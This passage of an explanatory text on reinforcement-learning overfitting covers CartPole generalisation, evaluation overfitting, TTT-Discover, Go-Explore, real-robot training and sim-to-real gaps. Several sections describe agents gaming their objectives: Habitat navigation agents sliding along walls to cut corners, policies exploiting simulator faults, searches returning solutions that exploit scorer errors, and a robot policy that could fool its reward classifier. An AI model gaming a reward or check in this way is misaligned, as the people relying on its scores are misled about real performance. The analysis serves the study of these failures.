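Experiments newer than the 2018 work of Packer and colleagues show that CartPole agents can overfit to the length of the pole. Mráz and Biedenkapp trained PPO agents on a small set of lengths, one per episode, and tested them on 16 lengths inside and outside the training range. The agents scored 410, or 429 if they could also observe the length. Changing the length during each training episode raised these scores to 463 and 468 with the best schedules. The researchers chose those schedules using the same test scores, which tends to exaggerate the gain.

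When the pole length stayed constant within each episode, performance on poles longer than any in training peaked early, then fell around the middle of training as the policy specialised in the lengths it was trained on. On lengths inside the training range, both kinds of training ended with similar scores. The agents with a constant length per episode had overfitted, but this would have done little harm if they were used only on poles within that range. The experiment does not show how an agent trained on only one length would do, because even these agents met several lengths across episodes.

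The difficulty with long poles also fits the linear model. To stop a pole falling at a given rate, the cart has to pick up speed in proportion to the pole's length, so it uses more of the track when the pole is long.

It also matters which constant changes. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) uses CartGoal, a cart-pole variant, to compare a baseline agent with two methods meant to improve generalisation. All three performed similarly when the mass of the cart or the pole changed. The baseline did best when gravity changed, and one of the other two methods did best when the pole length changed.

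In a harder version of the task, the pole starts out hanging down, so the agent has to swing it up before balancing it. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) compares controllers trained with and without random changes of up to 10% in every physical constant. It reports that the effect of these changes was "blurred" under the test disturbances. The comparison used only one controller for each kind of training, so it was unlikely to detect a small effect.

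### What a CartPole score cannot show

A return of 500 is good evidence that a policy can balance this pole. Researchers often also use it as evidence that the learning algorithm behind the policy is good. Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues (2011) explain why it is poor evidence for that in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*. They define evaluation overfitting as doing well in a test without doing well in the target distribution, the range of conditions the test is supposed to represent.

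One form of overfitting is environment overfitting, in which the learning algorithm itself is too specialised. A designer with a simulator can try many learning rates, starting values and ways of representing the state, and keep whatever works best on the benchmark. The designer learns more about the test with each trial and builds that knowledge into the algorithm. In the extreme case, an "algorithm" for MountainCar could follow the best known policy from the first step and outscore every program that actually learns. The same approach would work in CartPole with suitable controller gains built in.

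Whiteson and colleagues use "overfitting" more narrowly than the definition based on a reference class of environments. They call customising an algorithm to its target "fitting", which is always desirable, even if the algorithm then fails elsewhere. It becomes overfitting only when performance on the target suffers. In their terms, a narrow CartPole policy used only in CartPole is well fitted. They add that if the target is a single environment, learning has no uncertainty about the environment to reduce, and a planning method could replace it. The calculation of Kp and Kd is a small example, since it needed the equations of motion and no training.

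They propose testing algorithms on many environments drawn from a stated distribution. They demonstrated this with tile coding, a method that divides the range of each observation into tiles and learns a value for each tile. The ordinary version needs the range in advance, while an adaptive version stretches its tiles as new values appear. On a single benchmark, the adaptive version has no advantage because the designer can find out the range beforehand.

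Whiteson and colleagues created random variants of MountainCar, Acrobot and a navigation task called Puddle World, with added noise and distorted observations. They tuned each agent on 25 variants and tested it on 100 others. The adaptive agent clearly beat one whose fixed range was wide enough for every variant, and roughly matched one that was given the correct range each time. They acknowledge that they designed the variants to favour adaptation, but a test on one environment could not have shown the benefit of adapting.

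Single-environment tests can still give meaningful results if designers honestly try to ignore what they know about the benchmark, although even well-meaning researchers may build some of that knowledge in without noticing.

Comparisons between algorithms also depend on the measure used. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (Hamed, Naik and colleagues, 2026) compared three algorithms on 18 continuous-control tasks. PPO generally needed more interactions than SAC and TD-MPC2, but with many simulators running in parallel it often reached competitive performance in less wall-clock time. When the dynamics varied during training, none of the three had a consistent advantage, and the effect of the variation differed from task to task. A ranking on CartPole alone is therefore a poor guide to how algorithms will rank on a robot.

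## Problems solved once and machines trained where they work

Some policies are needed only until they produce one good answer, so how they would do on other problems is irrelevant. A designer may also want a narrow fit when a policy learns on the same robot, at the same bench, where it will later work.

### Reinforcement learning on a single problem

In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) train a large language model on one problem at a time, such as tightening a bound in mathematics or writing a faster kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor (GPU). Their method, TTT-Discover, starts from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and keeps training it while it works on the problem, with the goal of finding a solution better than any known one.

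A state is a candidate solution, such as the code of a kernel. An action is a stretch of reasoning followed by new code, which yields the next candidate. The reward is a number such as the inverse of the kernel's running time, or zero if the candidate fails a validity check. One run goes as follows:

1. The method keeps a store of earlier solutions and picks starting points from it for eight groups of attempts.
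2. The model writes 64 attempts in each group, or 512 in total.
3. A scorer rates each attempt, and the new solutions go into the store.
4. One training update makes the model more likely to write attempts like the best ones.
5. After 50 such rounds, the researchers keep the solution with the highest score.

That makes 25,600 attempts, at an estimated cost of about $500 per problem.

Step 4 differs from ordinary reinforcement learning, which would maximise the average reward. TTT-Discover maximises

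J_β(π) = E_s[ log E_a[ e^(βR(s,a)) ] ]

where s is the starting solution, a is an attempt and β is a positive number. For a given starting solution, dividing the logarithm by β gives almost the plain average when β is small, and approaches the best achievable reward as β grows. In the training update, each attempt counts in proportion to e^(βR). Suppose three attempts score 0.5 and a fourth scores 1. With β = 2 the fourth gets just under half of the total weight, and with β = 10 it gets 98%.

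No single β works well throughout training. A large value makes early updates unstable, while a small one leaves almost no signal later, when improvements are tiny. The method therefore sets β separately for each starting solution by limiting how far the reweighting can move the policy.

The choice of starting points in step 1 also favours the best result over the average. Each stored solution s gets the score

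Q(s) + c · P(s) · √(1 + T) / (1 + n(s))

Q(s) is the highest reward among the solutions written from s, or the reward of s itself if the method has not expanded s yet. P(s) is larger for solutions that rank higher in the store. T counts all expansions so far, n(s) counts those of s and its descendants, and c is a constant. The second term shrinks as the method expands a solution, so the method also tries others. Because an attempt can continue from an earlier one, the search can reach solutions too complex to write in one attempt.

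### Why a low average return does no harm

One hypothetical policy scores 0.6 on every attempt. Another scores 0.2 on 99% of attempts and 1 on the rest, for an average of 0.208. In ordinary deployment the first would be almost three times as good. But over 512 attempts the second has a 99.4% chance of scoring 1 at least once, while the first never will, so someone who needs a single solution should prefer the second. The objective above also favors the second. With β = 20, and after division by β, it gives the first policy 0.60 and the second 0.77.

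The measure of harm H compares expected returns in use, but here nobody uses the policy. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also point out that discovery has no separate deployment phase, so a policy can have a very low expected reward as long as it beats the record once.

### Results against the same number of plain attempts

As a baseline, the researchers also sampled 25,600 independent attempts from the same model with its weights frozen and kept the best. They needed this comparison to tell whether the learning and reuse helped or whether 25,600 tries would have been enough.

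| Problem | Best human | Best earlier AI | Best of 25,600 | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| TriMul kernel on an A100 GPU, microseconds (lower) | 4531 | none | 9220 | 2198 |
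| TriMul kernel on an H100 GPU, microseconds (lower) | 1371 | none | 5390 | 1161 |
| AtCoder fishing-net contest (higher) | 566,997 | 558,026 | 554,171 | 567,062 |

The Erdős problem is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two sets of equal size. For each difference k, one counts the pairs, one number from each set, that differ by k. The aim is to keep the largest count as small as possible relative to n. TTT-Discover lowered the best known upper bound from 0.380924 to 0.380876, an improvement 16 times as large as the previous one by AI. Plain repetition accounts for some of this 0.000048 improvement, since the baseline also lowered the bound, by 0.000018.

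Repeated attempts without training achieved very little on the A100 kernel. This baseline's kernel took twice as long to run as the best human entry, while TTT-Discover's took less than half as long. Both methods made the same number of attempts, but TTT-Discover used more total computation because it also trained.

The researchers also removed parts of the method one at a time on the H100 kernel, with one result per variant. The full method reached 1203 microseconds by their own timing. Reusing earlier solutions without any training reached 2061, and adding training on the average reward improved that only slightly, to 1986. Training without reuse reached 5274, close to the baseline's 5352. Training on one problem therefore isn't enough to explain the gains on this task. Most of them came from building on earlier solutions, and training helped much more when it favoured the best attempts.

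TTT-Discover fell short of the record on the second autocorrelation inequality and did not beat the top human entry in MLA-Decode, another kernel contest.

### Memorised moves in deterministic games

A sequence of moves can also solve a problem that only needs solving once. If a game always starts in the same state and responds to each move in the same way, replaying the moves of a successful episode reproduces its return exactly, which is why Brute could score so well on Atari games.

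*Go-Explore* (2019) took advantage of this in Atari games that are hard to explore. Its first phase stores promising situations, returns to them and explores from there, which yields fixed sequences of moves with high scores. Anyone who only wants to know whether a high score is possible in that exact game could stop after this phase.

These sequences are fragile, however. Most Atari games run on a timer that affects where hazards and items appear. If the player waits a random number of steps at the start, the game plays out slightly differently and, as *Go-Explore* notes, the same moves no longer work. A second phase therefore starts from the sequences and trains a neural network to handle the variation.

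The later version, *First return, then explore* (2020), calls the training method for this phase the "backward" algorithm. The agent first practises from a point near the end of a successful sequence, and its starting point moves back towards the beginning as it improves. The researchers then tested the agent with both random waiting and random repetition of actions. The two phases separate memorising from generalising. A narrow search finds a good route, and the designer adds training for robustness only if the route has to work under variation. Most of the methods that *Go-Explore* was compared with had to handle randomness throughout training, so the comparison is somewhat uneven.

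### When the solution has to work somewhere else

TTT-Discover discards its policy, but people may use the solution it finds, and a solution can overfit its scorer. A search for the maximum is especially vulnerable to scoring errors. Suppose a scorer wrongly gives a record score to one attempt in 10,000. This barely changes the average reward, but over 25,600 attempts the chance of at least one such error is 92%, and if one occurs, the search will return the faulty solution. An early error does more harm because the method trains towards that attempt and starts new ones from it.

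The best protection is a check that does not rely on the search's own scorer. For the Erdős bound, the solution is a step function with 600 pieces, and anyone can verify the bound by evaluating a formula at finitely many points. Davide Torlo, a mathematician who reviewed the result, called the verification straightforward.

Other scores are only a substitute for what people want. One of the problems was to remove noise from measurements of gene activity in single cells, and the winning program includes steps that directly optimise the benchmark's metric. Yuksekgonul and colleagues warn that a good score there does not guarantee biological validity. The organisers of the kernel contest raised a similar concern about the winning kernels, which store some numbers at low precision. The rules allow this, but it could cause numerical instability in full workloads. Neither case involved cheating,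 but a user with a different purpose would need to test the program again.

A rising score doesn't prove that the scorer is sound, either. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) deliberately rewarded incorrect answers while training a language model, Qwen2.5-7B. Its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems still rose from 40.8% to 57.0%, while correct rewards raised it to 71.0%. On logic puzzles that the model could hardly solve beforehand, incorrect rewards lowered its accuracy from 1.5% to zero, while correct rewards raised it to 42.6%. These are averages over many problems, so they bear only indirectly on a search for one solution, but they suggest that a bad scorer is easiest to miss on tasks the model is already good at.

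A program can overfit when the final test cases are hidden, even if the scorer is correct. AtCoder, a programming competition site, ranks entries on private tests. The researchers trained on tests they made with the contest's public generator, so a program could have fitted those tests and then done worse on the private ones. The official score of 567,062 shows that this did not happen to a serious extent, although the lead over the best human is only 65 points. For the cell data, they trained on measurements from the pancreas and tested on two other datasets. The program scored 0.71 and 0.73 on these, while the best existing method scored 0.64 on both.

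The hardware used in training and deployment can also differ. During training, the researchers timed the TriMul kernels only on H100 GPUs, and the fit to that chip didn't matter on the A100. They timed the MLA-Decode kernels on Nvidia's H200, although the contest uses AMD's MI300X. Those kernels didn't beat the top human entry. The mismatch may have contributed, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect.

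### Robots that learn at their own workbench

A robot that trains on the real task has no simulator to overfit to. This matters most for jobs that involve contact. Qiao, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Semantics-to-Contact* that industrial insertions can have clearances below 0.1 mm, and that the forces involved are hard to simulate. On the real machine, the policy trains with the actual joint friction and camera position, which the designer wants it to fit. This approach uses the deployed machine from the start, rather than further training a policy learned in simulation.

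Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) made this practical for a range of tasks with HIL-SERL, described in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. An operator first steers the robot to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. These examples are used to train a classifier that detects from camera images whether the task is complete, and its output is the reward. The operator then gives 20 to 30 demonstrations. Next, the robot practises, and the operator takes over briefly with a 3D mouse when it gets stuck, which becomes rarer as the policy improves. The learning algorithm draws half of each batch from the human data and half from the robot's practice.

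*ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a recent successor of the same name on five tasks with a UR5e robot arm. The system learns from successful human actions how valuable a good action should be, and it looks for better actions only close to those human actions. The table gives examples from both systems, with success rates for the final policies working without human help.

| Task | System | Training time | Success |
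|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card into a motherboard | HIL-SERL | 1.5 hours | 100% |
| Assemble a car dashboard with two arms | HIL-SERL | 2 hours | 100% |
| Fit a timing belt with two arms | HIL-SERL | 6 hours | 100% |
| Unscrew a bottle cap | ReF-HIL | about 18 minutes | 100% |
| Pick up a plug and insert it into a socket | ReF-HIL | about 41 minutes | 91.7% |
| Route two branches of a cable | ReF-HIL | about 62 minutes | 95.0% |

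The times are not directly comparable. HIL-SERL's include stops and scripted movements, while ReF-HIL's exclude preliminary training and run until recent success had reached at least 90%. HIL-SERL's success rates come from 100 trials per task, and a policy with a true success rate of 97% would pass all 100 about one time in twenty.

The success rates also depend heavily on who runs the system and for how long. When Luo, Wang and colleagues ran HIL-SERL on their own robot as a baseline, its success rate was 16.7% on pushing a T-shaped block into place and at most 6.7% on the other four tasks. The tasks and training budget differed from those in the original work, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other. Their error bars come from repeated tests of a finished policy, so they don't show how reliably a new training run would succeed.

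Other successors report gains over earlier methods. *Res-HIL* (2026) reports a 100% success rate on an easy peg-in-hole task after 10 minutes of online training, and a final success rate of at least 88% on each of five tasks. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports that average success rose from 58.0% to 82.5% and training time fell from 80.7 to 63.0 minutes.

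Even when a robot trains on the machine where it will be deployed, some conditions can differ between training and deployment. An operator may intervene during training but won't be there afterward, so only tests without intervention measure deployed performance. The training reward can also differ from actual task success. HIL-SERL's reward classifier is usually more than 95% accurate, but it can still mistake an image of an improperly seated part for success. A policy could learn to produce such images. Luo, Xu and colleagues collect extra examples when they find false positives.

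### When the work cell changes

Qiao and colleagues trained HIL-SERL on six insertion tasks over a black tablecloth, where it succeeded in 90.83% of trials. With the same robot and tasks, it failed all 120 trials over a patterned tablecloth, all 120 in strong sunlight and all 120 under coloured light. The positions of the parts varied in these tests, but they had also varied over the black cloth, so the change in appearance probably caused the failures.

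The HIL-SERL paper had not claimed otherwise, and it states that its experiments did not include extensive randomisation or tests of generalisation in unstructured environments. Its policies did cope with some physical disturbances, such as a motherboard that moved during insertion, because the robot practised from varied starting positions and measured its movements relative to its own gripper. The later tests suggest that this tolerance of changes in position did not extend to changes in appearance.

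Qiao and colleagues' method replaces the background of the camera images with random textures during training and leaves the physical contact real. A separate vision-language model guides the arm close to the target. The method scored 94.17% over the black cloth and between 69% and 84% in the changed scenes. Without the random backgrounds, it failed all 40 trials in a test that combined sunlight with a red cloth, so guidance to the right spot was not enough. Even with them, it failed on both tasks the researchers tried after swapping the white charger for a black one.

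Some policies trained on real robots are less brittle. *RL-100* (2025) describes a robot that made juice for visitors in a shopping mall for seven hours without a failure, although it had not trained there. This single demonstration does not establish which changes the policy would still work under.

The simplest remedy for a designer with a fixed cell is to keep it fixed by covering the windows, using the same lamps and checking new batches of parts. If changes are rare, the designer can also retrain the robot. An hour or two of supervised practice is acceptable for a new product line, and HIL-SERL's developers suggest their approach for factories that make many products in small numbers. Retraining can't keep up with sunlight that moves across the bench during the day.

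## How policies trained in simulation fail on real hardware

A robot can learn some workbench tasks with an hour or two of practice on the real machine. Learning to walk or fly usually takes far more practice, and the robot could damage itself in the process, so designers tend to train it in a simulator. Simulators can run faster than real time, and modern ones run thousands of robots in parallel on GPUs. Even at normal speed, 4,000 simulated robots accumulate a year of practice in a little over two hours. Simulated falls don't damage the real robot, and the program can restart an episode from any state.

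The drawback is that training and deployment no longer match, so the identity argument does not apply. The sim-to-real gap of a policy π is

J_sim(π) − J_real(π)

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) defines the performance gap as the absolute difference between a policy's performance in simulation and its performance on real hardware. It uses "reality gap" for the difference between the simulator and the real world. A simulator can be wrong in ways that hardly affect a given policy, so a policy can transfer well despite a large reality gap.

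### Where simulators and hardware differ

The table combines the causes and symptoms that Aljalbout and colleagues describe with the diagnostic tests in *Physical AI*. It covers the same ground as the five-component check, but it starts from what an engineer sees when a robot fails.

| Source of the gap | What the simulator gets wrong | Symptom on the robot | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Mass, friction, bending parts, contact between surfaces | Overshooting, slipping, jamming | Replay the same commands in both places and compare the motion |
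| Actuators | Motors that respond instantly and in exact proportion | Weak or jerky movement, jitter near zero speed | Command fast reversals and compare the response with the command |
| Delay | Instant communication, different control rates | Late or unstable movement, freezing | Measure the time from sensor reading to movement |
| Sensing | Images without blur, simple random noise | Correct movement in the wrong place, failures in certain light | Compare sensor readings for matching states |
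| Uncovered situations | Too few objects, layouts or starting states | Failures concentrated on unfamiliar cases | Break down the results by condition |
| Wrong success criterion | Success that would not count in reality | Good simulated scores for useless outcomes | Check the criterion against physical results |

Some differences between simulation and hardware are easy to overlook. Few simulators model the drop in a battery's voltage under load. Engineers often add safety limits to a real robot, such as virtual walls, that were absent during training. An insertion task may count as solved in simulation once the part reaches the right depth, even if it would not stay in place in a real fixture.

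Several causes can produce the same symptom. An arm might overshoot because the simulated friction was wrong or because its commands arrive late. To narrow this down, engineers can record the actions and states of a real run, feed the same actions into the simulator, and calculate the replay error:

E = (1/T) · Σ ‖s_sim − s_real‖²

The sum runs over the T steps of the recording. The policy chooses no actions during the replay, so it cannot compensate for differences between the simulator and the robot. A high error is strong evidence of a reality gap, but a low error is evidence of a good match only for the kind of motion in the recording. For example, slow movements in free space do little to test the simulated motors, as does a grasp that never slips for simulated friction. Different combinations of motor strength and load can also produce almost the same motion, so the error can be low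 even when the simulator has both values wrong.

*Physical AI* gives an example of robots that open drawers in office kitchens. At one site, the robots approach and grasp the handle correctly, but the drawer sticks. When engineers rebuild the scene in simulation, the approach looks the same but the drawer opens easily. This suggests the error is in the simulated drawer, not in the robot's vision or grasp. Pulling the real drawer with a force sensor reveals a soft-close damper and a catch that the simulation lacked.

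Training makes simulator errors more damaging because it selects policies for high simulated returns, and exploiting the errors can raise those returns.

### Selecting policies that the simulator overrates

Suppose ten policies all have a true value of 50 on the real robot, and each simulated score contains an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5. The largest of ten such errors averages 1.54 standard deviations, so the highest score averages about 57.7, even though the policy that received it has a true value of 50. With a hundred policies, the highest score averages 62.5.

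In that example the designer is disappointed but loses nothing, because all ten policies are equally good. Suppose there is also an eleventh policy that is truly worth 52 and that the simulator scores without error. More than 98% of the time, at least one of the original ten will outscore it in simulation, and the designer will deploy a worse policy.

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this overestimate the simulation optimisation bias:

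b = E[ max_θ Ĵₙ(θ) ] − max_θ E[ J(θ, ξ) ] ≥ 0

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters and ξ for physical parameters such as mass and friction. Ĵₙ(θ) is the policy's average return over n simulated environments with randomly drawn values of ξ. The first term is the expected score of the policy that looks best in those n environments. The second is the highest expected return any policy can achieve over the full range of ξ.

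The bias cannot be negative. In every sample, the highest score is at least as high as the score of the truly best policy. That policy's average score is its true value, so the average highest score cannot be lower than that value.

Muratore and colleagues illustrate the problem with a person in a catapult who wants to fly as low as possible but does not know whether the planet is Mars or Venus. For simplicity, suppose the planets are equally likely, the ideal catapult setting is 0 on Mars and 1 on Venus, and the height is the squared distance from the ideal setting. The best compromise is 0.5, which gives a height of 0.25 on either planet. Someone who has to choose a setting based on n random trials will pick the share of trials that were on Venus. On average, they will expect a height of 0.25(1 − 1/n) but reach 0.25(1 + 1/n). With two trials, they will expect 0.125 and reach 0.375. With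 a hundred trials, the expected and actual heights are nearly equal.

Training on more simulated variants therefore reduces the bias. Muratore and colleagues do this, using a form of domain randomisation, and stop training when an estimate of the remaining shortfall is small enough. Without further training, their policies worked on two real balancing machines, one of them a cart-pole.

The calculation assumes that the real robot belongs to the same range of conditions as the simulated variants. If all the variants share a fault, averaging over more of them will not remove it.

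### Exploiting faults in the simulator

According to *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), Koos and colleagues proposed in 2010 that the best solutions in simulation often rely on effects that the simulator models poorly. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (2013) therefore predicts a trade-off between how well a solution performs in simulation and how well it transfers to a real robot.

*Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) studied indoor navigation agents trained in Habitat, a simulator used for a public competition. Each agent receives camera images and the relative position of a goal, and must stop within 20 centimetres of that goal. When an agent hit a wall, the simulator let it slide along the surface, whereas a real robot would stop. Agents trained at large scale learned to cut corners by sliding, and some of their paths were shorter than the best legitimate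 route.

To find out how much this mattered, the researchers scanned a laboratory in three dimensions and ran nine navigation models in both the real room and its simulated copy. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.18, so success in simulation was a poor guide to which model would do better on the robot. Changing a few simulator settings to raise the correlation brought it to 0.844. For a measure that also rewards short paths, the correlation rose from 0.603 to 0.875. Of the 36 pairs of models, the number that swapped order between simulation and reality fell from nine to five.

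These correlations are imprecise because they come from only nine models. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval around 0.18 runs from about −0.55 to 0.75. The researchers also chose the new settings because they produced a high correlation, so 0.844 may be somewhat too high. But the sliding is a clear fault regardless of the exact correlation.

Researchers can switch sliding off, but *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (2025) found that Habitat still allowed it by default. Most of the public code the paper examined turned sliding off, but agents for one method, FGPrompt, were trained and tested with it on.

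An agent that will only run in Habitat loses nothing by sliding along walls. Sliding becomes harmful when someone puts the policy on a robot or uses its Habitat score to predict how well a robot will perform. More training in the same simulator may increase the harm, because the agent gets better at exploiting sliding.

### Drifting into unfamiliar states

Small errors can also add up and make a policy fail, even if it doesn't exploit the simulator. Suppose a robot has a 1% chance at every step of leaving the states its policy practised in. Over 200 steps, the chance of leaving at least once is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. Halving the chance per step only lowers this to 63%.

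The harm from a departure depends on whether the robot can recover. *Physical AI* summarises two results for imitation learning, in which a policy copies an expert. Suppose each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, and the policy errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits. Over T steps, the policy's extra penalty relative to the expert can grow in proportion to T²ε, because one early error can spoil every later step. The second result applies when the expert also demonstrates what to do in states the learner reaches by itself. If one wrong action adds at most u to the remaining penalty, the main part of the extra penalty grows only in proportion to uTε.

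If an episode lasts T = 200 steps and the chance of an error at each step is ε = 0.001, the robot loses about 20 steps per episode on average when an error ruins the rest of the episode, but only about one when it recovers within five steps.

A reinforcement learning agent practises in the states its own mistakes lead to, which is an advantage over simply copying demonstrations. In simulation, however, it experiences only the consequences the simulator can produce. If a real gearbox has play that the simulated one lacks, the robot may end up in positions that never occurred during training.

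Feedback can correct drift if the robot's sensors detect it and the policy has learned how to respond. A walking robot that slips 1 centimetre to the side at every step will be 2 metres off course after 200 steps if it replays a fixed sequence of movements. If it instead measures its position and corrects 20% of the deviation at each step, the deviation will level off at 5 centimetres, whatever causes the slip.

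The same correction fails if the measurement is wrong or late. If the position sensor is off by 30 centimetres, the robot will steadily follow the wrong line. If the readings are old, it will keep correcting an error it has already fixed. In this example, the correction still works with readings up to seven steps old, but at eight steps the robot swings from side to side, farther each time. Feedback also comes too late if the first error causes a fall or breaks something.

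### Breakout through a camera and an emulated keyboard

Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues (2026), in *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap*, measured the loss in a setting where the rules of the task stay the same and only the connection to it changes. They used the Atari game Breakout in three versions:

- **Simulation:** the agent receives the game's images directly, and the game waits for each action.
- **Camera only:** the agent sees the game through a camera pointed at a monitor, but the game still waits.
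- **Full rig:** the game runs on a second computer at 60 frames per second without waiting. The agent watches through the camera and acts through a circuit board that imitates a keyboard and holds each key down for about 116 milliseconds.

The equipment cost less than $400, not counting the computers. The full rig has no moving parts, so it avoids the wear and overheating motors that affected the joystick robots in *Physical Atari*.

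The researchers trained one agent in each version with DQN for 10 million steps. They report a human-normalised score:

(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

Random play scores 0 and an average human player scores 1. Each result below is the average of the middle half of 100 test episodes.

| Where the agent trained | Training time | In simulation | Camera only | Full rig |
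|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.3 days | 11.61 | 0.006 | 0.021 |
| Camera only | 8.2 days | not reported | 0.65 | not reported |
| Full rig | 19.1 days | not reported | not reported | 0.49 |

On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1, the agent trained in simulation scored 11.61, but it scored barely above 0 once it had to use the camera. The reported 1160% loss relative to human performance is the difference between these two scores as a percentage of the human player's lead over random play, which is why it can exceed 100%. As a share of its own normalised score, the agent lost 99.8% on the full rig.

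The camera alone was enough to cause the failure. In the camera-only version, the game still waited for each action, so delay cannot explain it. The camera's images were slightly blurred and distorted, and they were darker than the originals, with somewhat different colours. According to Zhou and colleagues, these changes would not stop a person from playing.

The measured harm from training in simulation accounts for only 0.47 of the 11.6 gap. On the full rig, the agent trained there scored 0.49 and the agent trained in simulation scored 0.02. The rest reflects how much harder the game was to learn through this equipment. The agent took 10 million steps in 19.1 days, an average of only about six actions per second, and the game kept running between actions. Another training method might do better on the rig, which would make the harm from using the simulation-trained agent greater.

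Agents trained on the rig also overfit to its setup. When the researchers shifted the camera crop up by 5 pixels, the score of the agent trained on the full rig fell from 0.49 to 0.02, and that of the camera-only agent fell from 0.65 to 0.02. Zhou and colleagues advise anyone repeating the experiment to train new agents on their own equipment, because agents usually transfer poorly between copies of a platform.

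The experiment covers one game and one learning algorithm, with one trained agent per version, so it does not show how much the results vary between training runs. It also did not test domain randomisation or any other method designed to help transfer. The near-total failure was that of an ordinary DQN agent trained without such methods, and it may not be typical of simulation-trained policies in general.

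### Smaller gaps and successful transfers

The loss in performance on real robots can be much smaller. *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (Chua, Scicluna and Paul, 2026) reports that Spot, a four-legged robot sent to find objects on a university floor, succeeded in 30 of 66 trials (45.5%). The same method's success rate in simulation was 53.9%.

This system combines pretrained image recognition, a map of promising places to search and a standard path planner, rather than relying on a policy learned by reinforcement learning in the simulator. The loss may have been modest partly because no single network had learned to depend on both the simulator's images and its physics. The study does not test this explanation.

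The failures still fit the list of causes. The robot's depth camera had a shorter usable range than the simulated one, and motion blur hid large objects until the researchers lowered the thresholds for recognising them. In two trials, an operator stopped the robot because it was about to walk into glass it had not detected. In five others, it entered an off-limits area. Leaving out these seven trials raises the success rate to 50.8%.

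The comparison between simulation and reality is only approximate, however, because the simulated tests took place in homes and used only medium and large objects, while Spot also had to find small ones such as a whiteboard marker. Without the small objects, Spot succeeded in 25 of 48 trials (52%). The overall success rate, based on only 66 trials, is also uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way, so the study does not establish that the method did worse on the real robot.

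Policies trained by reinforcement learning in simulation do transfer to real hardware in some fields. Aljalbout and colleagues cite racing drones that beat human champions. *Physical AI* describes transfer without real-world training as routine for legged robots when designers vary the simulated dynamics and model the motors from data. It cites Ai and colleagues (2025), who trained walking policies on about 1,000 computer-generated robot bodies. Their best policy then worked without further training on two real robots absent from its training, the four-legged Unitree Go2 and the humanoid H1.

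Transfer is harder in manipulation, where success depends on contact, soft materials and vision, all of which simulators reproduce less well. *Physical AI* also cautions that "zero-shot" usually means only that nobody trained the policy further on the real robot. The designers may still have used real measurements to adjust the simulator or to choose which version of the policy to deploy.

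## Measuring overfitting before deployment

A trial on the real robot is the most direct way to find out whether a policy transfers, but it is slow, and a bad policy can break the robot. Faster, safer tests can weed out many bad policies first. A designer who has found that all five components are the same in training and deployment can skip these tests, because the policy's score in the training environment is already its score in deployment.

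In each test, the designer freezes the policy, runs it under new conditions and compares the result with the training score. The table lists the tests in order of the resources they require, from least to most.

| Test | What a drop in score can reveal | What the test misses |
|---|---|---|
| New random seeds in the training environment | Memorised sequences of moves, lucky starts | Anything that is the same for every seed, such as the map or the physics |
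| Held-out environments of the same kind | Memorised levels | Habits that work in every level the generator can produce |
| Parameters beyond the training range | Dependence on a particular mass, delay or traffic pattern | Effects for which the simulator has no parameter |
| A second simulator | Dependence on the first simulator's faults | Faults that both simulators share |
| A short trial on the real system | Errors of any kind that occur during the trial | Rare failures, slow drift, conditions that did not come up |

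### New random seeds and sticky actions

The effect of a new seed depends on the environment. In CartPole, it changes only the four numbers in the starting state. In a maze generator, it changes the whole maze, so testing on new seeds already tests the agent on held-out environments. The original Atari emulator has no randomness, so a new seed doesn't change the game.

Researchers therefore add randomness to Atari games themselves. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, proposed "sticky actions", which sometimes repeat the agent's previous move. If the agent chooses aₜ at step t, the game executes

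Aₜ = aₜ with probability 1 − ζ, or aₜ₋₁ with probability ζ

With the usual ζ of 0.25, a memorised sequence with 20 changes of move has about a 0.3% chance (0.75²⁰) of running unaltered. According to *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019), sticky actions drastically affect algorithms that exploit the emulator's determinism but do not hurt more robust learners such as DQN.

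Zhang and colleagues showed in 2018 that a policy can survive sticky actions and still have memorised its levels. They trained maze agents without added randomness, then tested them on the training mazes with sticky actions, random starting positions or both. Agents that did badly on new mazes still scored highly in these tests. Even when ζ was varied, an agent trained on 10 mazes scored nearly the same as one trained on 10,000. A repeated move puts the agent only slightly off its route, and a neural network, unlike a fixed list of moves, can carry on from there because it reacts to what it observes.

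Adding the same randomness during training did not reliably prevent overfitting either. Random starts and sticky actions each helped a little on new mazes, but the agents could still memorise mazes whose rewards were random. But in CoinRun, their platform game, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on 500 levels and replaced some of the agents' moves with random ones. This improved scores on new levels more than any standard form of regularisation they tried. How much added randomness helps therefore seems to depend on the task.

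### Held-out mazes and levels

Zhang and colleagues measured memorisation directly by testing agents on a separate pool of mazes. The table gives the average return of the three best agents in each case on the simplest type of maze, where the maximum is 2.1.

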